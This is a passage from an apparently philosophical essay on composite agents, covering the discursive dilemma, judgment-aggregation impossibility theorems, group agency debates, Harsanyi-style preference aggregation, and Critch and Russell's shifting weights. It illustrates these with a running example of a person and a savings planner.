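The remaining option is to accept that several answers may be equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that, for anyone who takes the intentional stance, different interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. This is harmless for many purposes. For example, a bank that only needs to know how much money will arrive each year, under whatever cap the law sets, can use any of the three interpretations.

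It is more harmful for someone who wants to act on the answer. If the government raises the default to 20 percent, the bank will receive 60 or 40 percent of the person's income, depending on which story is true. A friend who wants to help the person should leave the rate alone in the obedience story and try to halve it in the other two.

Explanations that agree about all behaviour can still disagree completely about what would be good for the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about unreliable reward signals to show how badly a helper could do as a result. If the helper can't rule out any possible wants, then whatever it does, there are some wants for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall possible. For the savings pair, evidence from outside the record, such as what the person says they want, can narrow the possibilities a good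 deal. But the person's answer helps only if we assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly, and the planner may have influenced both.

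## When a group holds attitudes its members lack

In the compromise story, the savings pair steers toward 60 percent although neither component's ideal is 60. That may be just a by-product of averaging, but a group can also hold a belief that every member rejects without averaging anything, because of how it reasons from premises to a conclusion.

### The discursive dilemma

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

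| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each judge's are consistent. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach and then apply the law. A majority accepts each premise, but only judge 3 accepts both.

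List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat this as a dilemma for any group that reasons about connected questions. The group can either follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent by overruling the majority somewhere. It can overrule the majority on a premise instead of the conclusion. For example, the court could start from the majority votes for a contract and against liability, and infer that there was no breach.

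### The impossibility theorem

Other voting rules run into the same trouble. List and Pettit consider a group of at least two people who judge two propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts either a proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows). The group wants a rule that always gives it judgments with the same three properties. The rule must also meet three conditions:

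- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of opinions, provided each member's own opinions are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which opinions. If two members swap all their judgments, the group's judgments stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

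No rule can do all this, and the three judges illustrate why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. "Contract", "breach" and "not liable" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to find that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction.

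The argument works for any larger odd number of judges. We can add judges in pairs, one answering yes to everything and one answering no, and the three propositions will still have equal support. With an even number, half the members may accept "P and Q" while the other half reject it. The rule must then accept both the proposition and its negation, or neither. A composite of two components has this problem whenever they disagree about the proposition.

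A group that wants to reason consistently therefore has to give something up, and its choice affects who governs it. If it gives up anonymity, it can appoint one member whose judgments count as the group's, and that member governs. If it gives up completeness, it can require larger majorities. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k propositions never contradicts itself if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. The three judges vote on three propositions, so more than two thirds of them, meaning all three, would have to agree on a proposition, and in the example they would decide nothing.

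Giving up universal domain means relying on the members to disagree in an orderly way. If an odd number of members can line up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it, majority voting gives the group the same judgments as the member in the middle. By the fourth test, that member governs, but only while the others' opinions keep that member in the middle.

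A group that gives up systematicity can vote on some propositions, the premises, and accept whatever follows from them. This works well if the members agree on which propositions to treat as premises. It also allows the group to accept something that no member accepts.

### A belief that neither component holds

Suppose the person has a new planner, one with no liking for saving as such. They agree to raise the savings rate if and only if two things are true:

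- p: the person will stop working at 60.
- q: investments will grow slowly.

The person knows more about p and decides it for the pair, while the planner knows more about q and decides that.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Accepts (and decides) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Planner | Rejects | Accepts (and decides) | Rejects |
| Pair | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The person plans to stop at 60 but expects investments to do well. The planner expects slow growth but predicts that the person will put off retirement, as many of its other customers have. Neither sees any need for a higher rate. But the pair accepts the person's view about retirement (p) and the planner's view about growth (q), so it accepts "p and q" and raises the rate.

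Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, give a similar example about a climate committee. Half the members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a certain threshold, and the other half on whether emissions above that threshold would lead to global warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other's. If the committee adopts the experts' answer to each question, its two findings together imply global warming, which every member rejects.

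Dietrich and List prove that such cases are bound to arise. If the propositions are connected in certain ways, no rule that works for every combination of rational opinions can give two members the final say on one proposition each, respect every unanimous judgment, and always be consistent. Respecting unanimity is the Pareto condition applied to judgments.

The result generalises one that the economist Amartya Sen proved about preferences in 1970, and it covers desires as well as beliefs. In an example adapted from Sen, two people called Lewd and Prude each own a copy of a scandalous book, and each decides whether to read his own. Lewd wants to read it and Prude wants not to. But both want Prude to read it if Lewd does, because Lewd would enjoy Prude's disgust and Prude would want to know what Lewd has been exposed to. If they adopt all these desires as a pair, they want Lewd to read the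 book, Prude to read it if Lewd does, and Prude not to read it.

In the savings pair, the person's judgment governs on p and the planner's on q, but neither's judgment governs on whether to raise the rate. Both components have influence, since the rate would have stayed the same if either had changed its mind about its own premise, yet neither gets its way. Their position is the opposite of that of the person who got their way 95 times in 100 without influencing anything. A component that could choose the procedure after hearing the other's views would have more power, because it could bring about the rise by insisting that the pair vote on the premises, or prevent it by asking for a vote on the conclusion.

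The example works only if neither component defers to the other. If the person accepted the planner's judgment about slow growth, the person would accept both premises and therefore the conclusion. Dietrich and List prove that one member who adopts the others' judgments on their own subjects is enough to prevent the conflict. Dividing the premises by expertise may make this more likely but does not guarantee it, because people can let someone else decide a question without coming to believe the answer, as a judge does after losing a vote.

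### From group attitudes to group agents

Suppose instead the person and the planner both reject both premises. Each still rejects "p and q", but now the pair does too. So someone who knew only what the components thought about the conclusion could not predict what the pair would conclude.

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List calls the relationship between a group's attitudes and its members' attitudes holistic supervenience. The group's attitudes cannot change unless the members' attitudes or other contributions change, but the group's attitude to one proposition may depend on the members' attitudes to many others. He compares this to some theories of mind, on which a person's beliefs depend on neurons without matching them one by one.

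Pettit (2003) uses this to argue for group agents in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. As a group with a purpose makes judgments, its past judgments eventually settle what it ought to think about a new question. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Even if every member is consistent, a majority may vote yes, and the party will then have promised more than it can pay for. Voters would not take such a party seriously for long. The party therefore has to keep its judgments consistent as a group, usually by letting earlier decisions settle later ones.

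Pettit thinks such a group meets the ordinary standard for being an agent. It forms judgments and intentions, keeps them reasonably consistent over time, and acts on them. It is also distinct from its members, because its attitudes can differ from all of theirs. In his example, three workers who own their company consider forgoing a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the protection would work, and whether they can bear the loss. Each worker votes no on a different question, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but the group answers yes to every question by two votes to one. The chair can then announce that the group intends to forgo the rise before any member does. The members form their own intentions afterwards, because of the group's.

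Pettit also calls such groups persons, because others can hold them to what they have said. But he says they are persons only of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". Pettit (2023) counts states as group agents.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group agent begins. People become a group agent by undertaking to reason as one, but it is hard to see how they could do that together unless they were already an agent. Pettit's account of procedures suggests a partial answer. Members cannot vote on every procedure, since each vote needs a procedure of its own, so they must follow some simply because nobody objects.

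Many of the attitudes we attribute to groups do not involve a group agent. List distinguishes three kinds:

- An aggregate attitude is a summary of what the members think, such as the result of an opinion poll. An observer could average the original savings pair's ideals of 30 and 100 and get 65, but nothing the pair does need depend on that number.
- A common attitude is one that all the members hold, and all know that they all hold, and so on. If the person and the planner both prefer saving 30 percent to saving 10 and this is out in the open, they have a common preference.
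- A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent and guides what it does. The new pair's acceptance of "p and q" is a candidate, because the pair raises the rate as a result.

Inconsistent results in an opinion poll are no cause for concern, but inconsistent beliefs are a problem for a government that acts on them. List also describes how people can act together on an attitude that few of them hold, even when they don't form a group agent. For example, students on some campuses overestimate how comfortable others are with heavy drinking. The drinking may continue because each student defers to an opinion that the others don't have.

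### Is the group mind a figure of speech?

The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that talk of group beliefs is "plainly metaphorical". On his account, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. This is a good account of aggregate attitudes, but it does not fit Pettit's workers, none of whom supported the sacrifice that the group chose.

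Pettit also answers the worry that counting a group as well as its members counts the same thing twice. He agrees that the group could not exist without its members, and that copying all of them and their relations would copy the group's judgments too. He counts the group separately only because its attitudes can differ from theirs. A second worry is that a group merely behaves like an agent without being one. Pettit replies that few philosophers now think a mind has to be made of special material, and that the group's judgments come from its own internal organisation, not from someone controlling it remotely.

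A sceptic can accept all this and still say that there is only a set of people and a rule for combining their votes. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, develops a version of this view. He accepts that group intentions cannot all be fully rational and also all follow from members' attitudes by a rule. List and Pettit preserve full rationality by giving up the rule. Flanagan argues that they tacitly assume we can identify a group's intention without using a rule.

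Flanagan thinks this premise is false. People can tell us what they intend because they have a private way of knowing their own minds. A group cannot speak for itself, so its spokesperson has to work out its intention from how the members voted, which requires a rule. Flanagan therefore keeps the rule and accepts that the group may not be fully rational. He points out that people readily accept a court's decision even when the judges' published reasons, tallied by majority, contradict it. In a 1949 case, Justice Felix Frankfurter complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but that result was still the US Supreme Court's decision.

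Pettit has compared looking for a group's attitudes among its members to looking for a person's attitudes among neurons. Flanagan replies that a person can testify and a group cannot. This reply is convincing for single decisions such as verdicts, where we do look up the votes, but less convincing for goals that a group pursues over many years. We can learn a good deal about what a dog wants by watching it, even though it cannot testify either.

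A rule can produce an attitude that no member holds, as when the savings pair follows a simple rule and accepts "p and q". Flanagan would deny only that the result must be rational, since a mechanical rule restores consistency without anyone reflecting on which judgment to revise. List and Pettit describe a more reflective procedure, in which members vote again on how to remove an inconsistency, but Flanagan observes that courts don't do this.

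In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) raises the possibility that group agency is a fiction. Fictionalists can treat talk of what a company believes as a useful pretence, like talk of the average family. They can then say that the savings pair has no belief about "p and q", only a procedure that raises the rate, but that would not make the belief the person's or the planner's.

### How members behave in practice

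The theorem's conditions may also have little to do with how groups decide. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, draw on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board or its predecessor. The board writes accounting rules for more than a hundred countries, and each of the conditions failed there:

- Two people chose all 14 original board members, looking for colleagues "by and large of like mind", so many combinations of opinion were never likely to arise.
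- Some members had far more influence than others. They dominated discussions and even wrote passages for the technical staff who were supposed to draft the rules for the board.
- The board withdrew a proposed rule after critics found that its definition of a liability conflicted with the board's own framework. Another of its rules, with a very similar definition, stayed in force.
- The board's predecessor needed a rule on financial instruments to satisfy stock exchange regulators. It copied most of an American one with little discussion of the details, so the vote depended on fear for the organisation's future more than on opinions about the contents.

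Alexander and Morley can explain all of this by the beliefs, ambitions and personalities of individuals. They conclude that a failure of systematicity does not show that a group is irreducible to its members. This is a strong reply to List and Pettit's claim, in their later book *Group Agency* (2011), that we have "little chance" of tracking what a group is disposed to do if we think only about individuals. But it doesn't follow that every group attitude belongs to some individual. We can explain completely why the accountants adopted the American rule without finding anyone who had thought through and endorsed each of its provisions. Likewise, we understand exactly why the savings pair accepts "p and q".

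Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, is more concerned about dishonest members. If the three judges vote on the premises, judge 1 can prevent a finding of liability by denying that there was a contract, despite believing there was one. The court then reaches the verdict judge 1 wanted, but bases it on a claim that only judge 2 believes. Moen argues that a group whose members do this will form false beliefs that we could not predict by treating it as a rational agent, and that we would do better to study its members.

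In Moen's main example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cutting emissions, so they vote that emissions do not cause warming, and the party adopts a belief that every member thinks is false. They hardly need to lie, because they can already outvote the third member on whether warming would oblige the party to act. Moen suggests they might lie anyway in case the others change their minds.

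List and Pettit recognise the problem. In their analysis, members have no reason to lie if the group judges each proposition separately and extra support for a proposition never turns the group against it. But judging propositions separately is part of systematicity, which a group gives up when it reasons from premises. Reasoning from premises therefore lets the group form beliefs of its own but also gives its members a reason to lie. List and Pettit also suggest encouraging members to care more about the premises than the conclusion, perhaps because people respect those who vote sincerely. Moen objects that this works only for idealised members.

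People also persuade themselves of convenient falsehoods, so a group's false beliefs alone don't show that it isn't an agent. Moen replies that a person who does this contains no smaller agents with plans of their own. Composite agents do contain such agents by definition, whether or not people do.

Dishonesty would change the result in the savings pair. The person could prevent the rise by saying that they will work past 60, and the planner could prevent it by predicting fast growth. Since both think the rise is unnecessary, one lie would give both what they want. The pair would then have a false belief about the person's retirement, or a belief about investments that the planner thinks is false, which may cause trouble in its other decisions.

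### When no component governs

If the person and the planner are honest and neither defers to the other, the pair raises the rate because of a judgment that neither of them holds. It can then be true that neither component governs, at least for this decision. Knowing every belief each component holds and every step of the procedure would not change that.

One member may still govern the pair. If the person can cancel the agreement and set the pair a new goal, then the person governs by the test of who can reset the top-level goal, even while the pair acts on a belief the person rejects. A member may also be able to refuse to carry out the pair's decision. Pettit holds that when a member's own aims conflict with the group's, the member decides whether to act for the group. For example, if the rate rises only when the person signs a form, the person can leave it unsigned.

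But suppose the rise is automatic and neither component can change the procedure alone. A friend who thinks the rise is a mistake cannot prevent it by convincing the person and the planner that it is unnecessary, because both already think so. The friend would have to persuade the person to retire later, or the planner to expect faster growth.

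## Combining two agents' beliefs and values into one

The pair that accepted "p and q" answered each question with yes or no, but most decisions depend on how likely something is and how much it would matter. Merging two components' probabilities and utilities into a single set for the pair is fairly easy if the components have the same beliefs, but if their beliefs differ, it is usually impossible without ignoring one component.

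### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the main positive result. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts. Suppose that each component ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the whole does too. Suppose also that the whole satisfies a strong form of the Pareto condition. It is indifferent whenever all the components are, and it prefers one lottery to another if some component does and no component disagrees. Then the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the components' utilities. For two components,

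W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + b,

where a₁ and a₂ are positive weights and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

If two lotteries give the person the same expected utility and also give the planner the same expected utility, both components are indifferent between them, so the pair must be too. The pair's expected utility therefore depends only on the components' expected utilities. When a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each component's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The same is true of the pair. For this to hold for every coin, fair or biased, the pair's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the components' expected utilities plus a constant.

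In the savings pair, the person's utility is −(s − 30)² and the planner's is −(s − 100)², where s is the savings rate in percent. If the person has a share w of the total weight, the pair's best rate is 30w + 100(1 − w). That is 65 percent with equal weights, and 60 percent with the compromise story's weights of 4 for the person and 3 for the planner. Who governs a pair like this is therefore a matter of degree. The pair pursues only the person's goals if w is 1 and only the planner's if w is 0.

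Some pairs have no fixed weights. When the planner proposes a rate and the person can veto it, raising the default from 0 to 20 lowers the rate from 60 to 40. To account for this, the person's share of the weight would have to rise from 4/7 to 6/7, although neither component's goals have changed.

A whole may also have good reasons not to maximise expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that it might care about fairness. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to whichever component gets it, and the weights are equal. Giving the prize to the planner has the same weighted total as tossing a coin for it, so by Harsanyi's theorem the pair must be indifferent, even though only the toss gives the person a chance. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, mention a similar example of a mother who would rather draw lots for a present than give it to one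 of her two children. Harsanyi replied that groups should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, and Amartya Sen answered that the dispute was about what those standards are.

### Comparing utility scales

A component's choices don't fix the scale of its utilities. If we multiply all the planner's utilities by 10, it will make the same choices as before, but we have to divide its weight by 10 to keep the pair's choices the same. So a weight of 4 for the person and 3 for the planner means nothing until we decide how to compare their utilities, although a weight of zero means the same on every scale.

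One solution is to rescale each component's utilities so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, proves that for groups of three or more, adding up these rescaled utilities and averaging the members' beliefs is the only rule that satisfies six particular conditions, one of which is that it treats all members alike.

If we rescale the savings pair's utilities too, the result depends heavily on which outcomes we count. The person's worst outcome is a rate of 100 percent, with a loss of 4,900, and the planner's is a rate of 0, with a loss of 10,000. Adding the rescaled utilities gives a best rate of 53 percent. Suppose the law then forbids rates above 60 percent. The pair could still choose 53, but the person's losses now range only from 0 to 900 and the planner's from 1,600 to 10,000. Rescaling again gives a best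 rate of 37 percent, so a ban on rates the pair would not have chosen has moved the result 16 points against the planner.

Sen raised a deeper objection, that utilities of this kind may not measure well-being because they come from choices between gambles. Someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 may get less satisfaction from the second $500 than from the first, or may just dislike risk, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. This was a problem for Harsanyi, who repeatedly used the theorem to justify utilitarianism (Mongin 1994). *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls the doubt about well-being "the standard objection". Mongin and Pivato think critics have overstated it, because further assumptions could give the numbers the meaning Harsanyi wanted. The objection matters less here, since a composite agent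 can pursue a component's goals without making that component better off. But we still need a common scale to say which component has more weight.

### When beliefs differ as well

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, but in practice reasonable people often disagree about them. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of a possible financial crisis in 2060, for which there may be no objective probability to agree on. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this problem for a single person by showing that someone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with probabilities of their own.

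It is much harder to extend this to a pair. Suppose the person thinks there is a 60 percent chance of an economic boom and a 40 percent chance of a slump, and the planner thinks the reverse. To satisfy the Pareto condition, the pair must again value each plan by a weighted sum of the components' expected utilities. With equal weights, what happens in a boom contributes

0.6 × (person's utility) + 0.4 × (planner's utility),

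and what happens in a slump contributes

0.4 × (person's utility) + 0.6 × (planner's utility).

The pair therefore has to favour the person's goals in a boom and the planner's in a slump. But an expected-utility maximiser of Savage's kind has a single utility function for all circumstances, so the pair cannot be such a maximiser. There are three exceptions. The components could have the same beliefs, in which case Harsanyi's theorem applies again. They could have the same utilities, in which case the pair can average their beliefs. Or one of them could have no weight.

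Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) found in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, first published in 1989, that two people who differ in both beliefs and values generally have no true compromise, because the only merged beliefs and values that respect their agreements are those of one of them. For larger groups, Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that, under some technical conditions, every rule is dictatorial if the whole only has to follow its members when they all strictly prefer the same option. No rule satisfies the stronger Pareto condition, because a dictator who is indifferent between two options would ignore another member's preference between them, which the condition forbids.

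Researchers have tried to escape these results by weakening other assumptions. If the pair's utilities can depend on whether there is a boom or a slump, its choices no longer reveal a single set of probabilities, so we can't say what it believes. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that even when we can identify such utilities, two people can compromise only under very restrictive conditions. Giving up expected utility doesn't help much either. Mongin and Pivato explain that the impossibility remains as long as the composite agent always prefers a plan that turns out better in every possible circumstance.

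Even when individuals are unsure of their probabilities, the whole can give weight to all of them only if there is a probability distribution that they all consider most plausible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) shows this for individuals who each consider many distributions and find some more plausible than others. An individual ranks one plan at least as high as another only if the first does well enough under every distribution, with more leeway under the less plausible ones. The result holds even though both the individuals and the whole may leave some plans unranked.

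Suppose the person thinks 50 percent is the most plausible chance of a slump, the planner thinks 51 percent is, and each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as its own. The pair must still follow one member and ignore the other. An earlier theorem by Eric Danan and colleagues, in which individuals either take a distribution seriously or don't, required only that there be some distribution they all take seriously. Nakamura's condition is much harder to meet, because the slightest difference breaks it.

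### Agreeing for opposite reasons

All these results rely on the Pareto condition, and Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that it is too broad. In Mongin's example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and habits that will end their traditional way of life, which they consider backward. The rest value that way of life and are sure the bridge will not threaten it, but they want a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but they would no longer be unanimous if they agreed about its effects.

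Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that someone who decides on a group's behalf needs a reason to choose one option over another, and that this reason must come from the members' beliefs and values, not from their preferences alone. In this case, those beliefs and values conflict. He concludes that the agreement is not an argument for the bridge, not that the bridge is a bad idea. Such cases are not rare. In Savage's theory, if two people have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree spuriously.

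An example adapted from Brandl shows how harmful such agreement can be. The pair can invest its money in a fund or keep it in cash.

| | Believed chance of a boom | Utility of fund in a boom | Utility of fund in a slump | Expected utility of fund | Utility of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Planner | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The person is indifferent and the planner prefers the fund, so the stronger Pareto condition requires the pair to choose the fund. But if both thought a boom had a 50% chance, the fund would be worth only 0.5 to each, and both would prefer cash.

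In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a remedy that applies the Pareto condition only to options for which everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. This makes a compromise possible in which the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs.

However, averaging can lose information that the members have. Here is an example from Mongin and Pivato, adapted to the savings pair. One of three tax laws will come into force. Both components initially give the first and third laws a 49 percent chance each and the second a 2 percent chance. The person then learns that it won't be the third law, and the planner learns that it won't be the first. Each now gives the second law a 4 percent chance and the other law it hasn't ruled out a 96 percent chance. So both think that a fund that pays 100 unless the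 second law comes into force is worth 96. They agree on all the probabilities that matter, so even the restricted Pareto condition requires the pair to buy the fund. But their combined information rules out the first and third laws, so the second law is certain and the fund will pay nothing.

In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) considers how a group's beliefs should change as it learns. Suppose one component thinks a slump has a 90 percent chance and the other thinks it has a 50 percent chance, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely if a slump is coming than if it isn't. Averaging their beliefs and then updating on the evidence gives 82 percent. Updating each belief first and then averaging gives 81 percent, so the pair's belief depends on the order of the two steps.

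Geometric averaging avoids this. With equal weights, it multiplies the two probabilities of each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they add to 1. In this example, the pair arrives at 86 percent in either order. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group stays rational as it learns only if it adds up its members' values and averages their beliefs geometrically. This rule also gives the right answer about the tax laws, because the pair assigns zero probability to any law that either component has ruled out.

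### Weights that shift toward the better predictor

Mongin's objection concerns someone who decides on behalf of others and needs good reasons. But the components themselves may be happy to accept a plan for opposite reasons. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe Alice and Bob, who jointly own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green.

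If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If instead it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both would prefer this bet on the colour.

A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot make the bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, cutting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore always gives the cake to Alice if r is above 2/3, always gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and always cuts it if r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but then either Alice or Bob can expect at most 20.

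Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to change as the robot learns. At each step, a robot that satisfies the Pareto condition maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) is the probability Alice originally assigned to what the robot has since observed, and E₁[U₁] is her expected utility under her updated beliefs. The second term is the same for Bob. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, giving it to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice, as the bet requires. When both owners have the same beliefs, P₁(o) equals P₂(o), the weights stay in the same proportion, and the result is Harsanyi's theorem.

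The weights can shift quickly. Suppose three events occur, and one component gave each of them a probability of 0.9 while the other gave 0.6. From equal weights, the first component ends up with

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.6³) = 0.729 / 0.945 = 0.77

of the total. In the savings pair, the rate would move from 65 percent to 84 if the planner made the better predictions, and to 46 if the person did. After ten such events, the better predictor would have 98 percent of the weight. The events need not have anything to do with savings, any more than the colour of the cake affects how good it is to eat. A person who agreed to this rule with a planner that knew more about the world would probably lose nearly all influence over the savings rate, even though the planner had never disobeyed or deceived anyone.

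The bet on the cake is also a case of spurious unanimity. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and an even split produces 40. If Alice and Bob both thought the colours equally likely, each would expect only 15 from the bet. Someone who cared equally about both of them would cut the cake in half. But the robot's owners judge it by their own beliefs. Critch hopes that rival nations offered an arrangement they find attractive will share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones.

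The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It leaves out any control they keep over the robot after building it. As Critch and Russell recognise, such a contract works only if both sides still honour it after the implicit bets are settled, and Bob may well reconsider when he sees a red cake.

### Agents as probability distributions

Critch and Russell keep each component's beliefs separate from its goals. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent both with a single probability distribution over outcomes. They draw on active inference, a theory in which an agent expects the outcomes it favours and acts to bring them about. For example, an agent that wants to stroke cats assigns a high probability to seeing itself stroke one.

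They combine agents by logarithmic pooling, which is another name for geometric averaging. If agents 1 and 2 give an outcome o the probabilities P₁(o) and P₂(o), and have weights β₁ and β₂ that add up to 1, the pool gives it

P(o) = P₁(o)<sup>β₁</sup> P₂(o)<sup>β₂</sup> / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many neural networks combine internal signals in this way, because they add up scores for each possible output before converting the scores into probabilities.

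Lee and colleagues measure an agent's welfare by its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. An agent gains from joining the pool if its average log score is higher when outcomes follow the pool's distribution than when they follow its own. With only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions cannot both gain. Suppose the person and the planner are choosing between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains, and the planner gives the sea a higher probability than the person does. The pool's probability lies between theirs. Moving up to it raises the person's average score only if the person gave the sea a probability above one half, and moving down to it raises the planner's only if the planner gave the sea a probability below one half. Both conditions cannot hold, because the planner's probability is higher than the person's.

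With three outcomes, both can gain:

| | Sea | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Planner | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pool, with equal weights | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Each component's average log score is −0.618 under its own distribution and −0.531 under the pool, a gain of about 0.087. Each nearly rules out the other's second choice, and because the pool multiplies probabilities, a very low one works almost like a veto. Most of the pool's probability therefore goes to the sea, which both put first. Under an ordinary average, the mountains and the city would each have a 15 percent chance, and each component would score about 0.85 lower than under its own distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never make some agents better off without making others worse off. They compare it to choosing a dictator at random, which is bad for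 anyone whose opponent wins. Even with logarithmic pooling, some groups of agents cannot all gain, whatever their weights.

The log score is a doubtful measure of welfare, though. When we use it to judge weather forecasters, we compare forecasts of the same weather, so an honest forecast gets the best average score. Lee and colleagues instead keep the forecast fixed and change the weather, so someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely counts as better off if rain becomes certain, whether or not they want any. The measure makes more sense if the probabilities represent only what the agent wants. But then the person in the example would do best if going to the sea were certain, with a score of −0.357, and it is unclear why someone acting alone would leave a 30 percent chance of going elsewhere.

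Lee and colleagues justify the choice by noting that developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text. But that training rewards a model for predicting the text accurately, not for changing the text to fit its predictions. The result about two outcomes also depends on the log score. Suppose the person wants to go to the sea but gives it a 30 percent chance, while the planner wants the mountains but gives the sea a 70 percent chance. If the pool gives the sea a 50 percent chance, both are better off.

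Finding agents that pool to a given distribution is also weak evidence that those agents are real parts of a system. Lee and colleagues prove that one can split any distribution into as many different agents as one likes, and caution that these agents need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. A change that benefits an agent also need not benefit the agents within it, just as a company may gain from a merger that is bad for its legal department.

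An agent's weight in the pool can also be misleading, because it can increase with little change in the composite's behaviour. Suppose a language model contains a helpful persona and a hostile one, and its developers increase the helpful persona's weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour nearly the same. If only the hostile persona opposes the helpful one, and no persona on the helpful side loses weight, then the hostile persona must gain weight to cancel out the change.

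Combining what two agents do can also give a different result from combining what they want. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat that wants a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, which lies to one side of the direct route to the large one. In another situation, it wants the large piece and a small pink one on the other side. If we average the two paths, the rat walks straight to the large piece and misses both small ones. A rat that wanted all three pieces would take a winding path to collect them.

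### Committees whose members all hold vetoes

A composite can also leave its components' values unmerged. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. If one member prefers pepperoni and another prefers mushrooms, the committee will keep whichever of the two it already has. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank some options against each other. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent committee would be willing to swap either pizza for the other.

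No single utility function can represent such preferences. Suppose the person and the planner can each veto any change to the current savings rate. Both prefer 20 percent to 10, so the pair will move from 10 to 20. But the pair won't move between 10 and 95, because the person prefers 10 and the planner prefers 95, and it won't move between 20 and 95 for the same reason. If having no preference meant having equal utility, 10 and 20 would each have the same utility as 95, and therefore as each other, even though the pair prefers 20 to 10.

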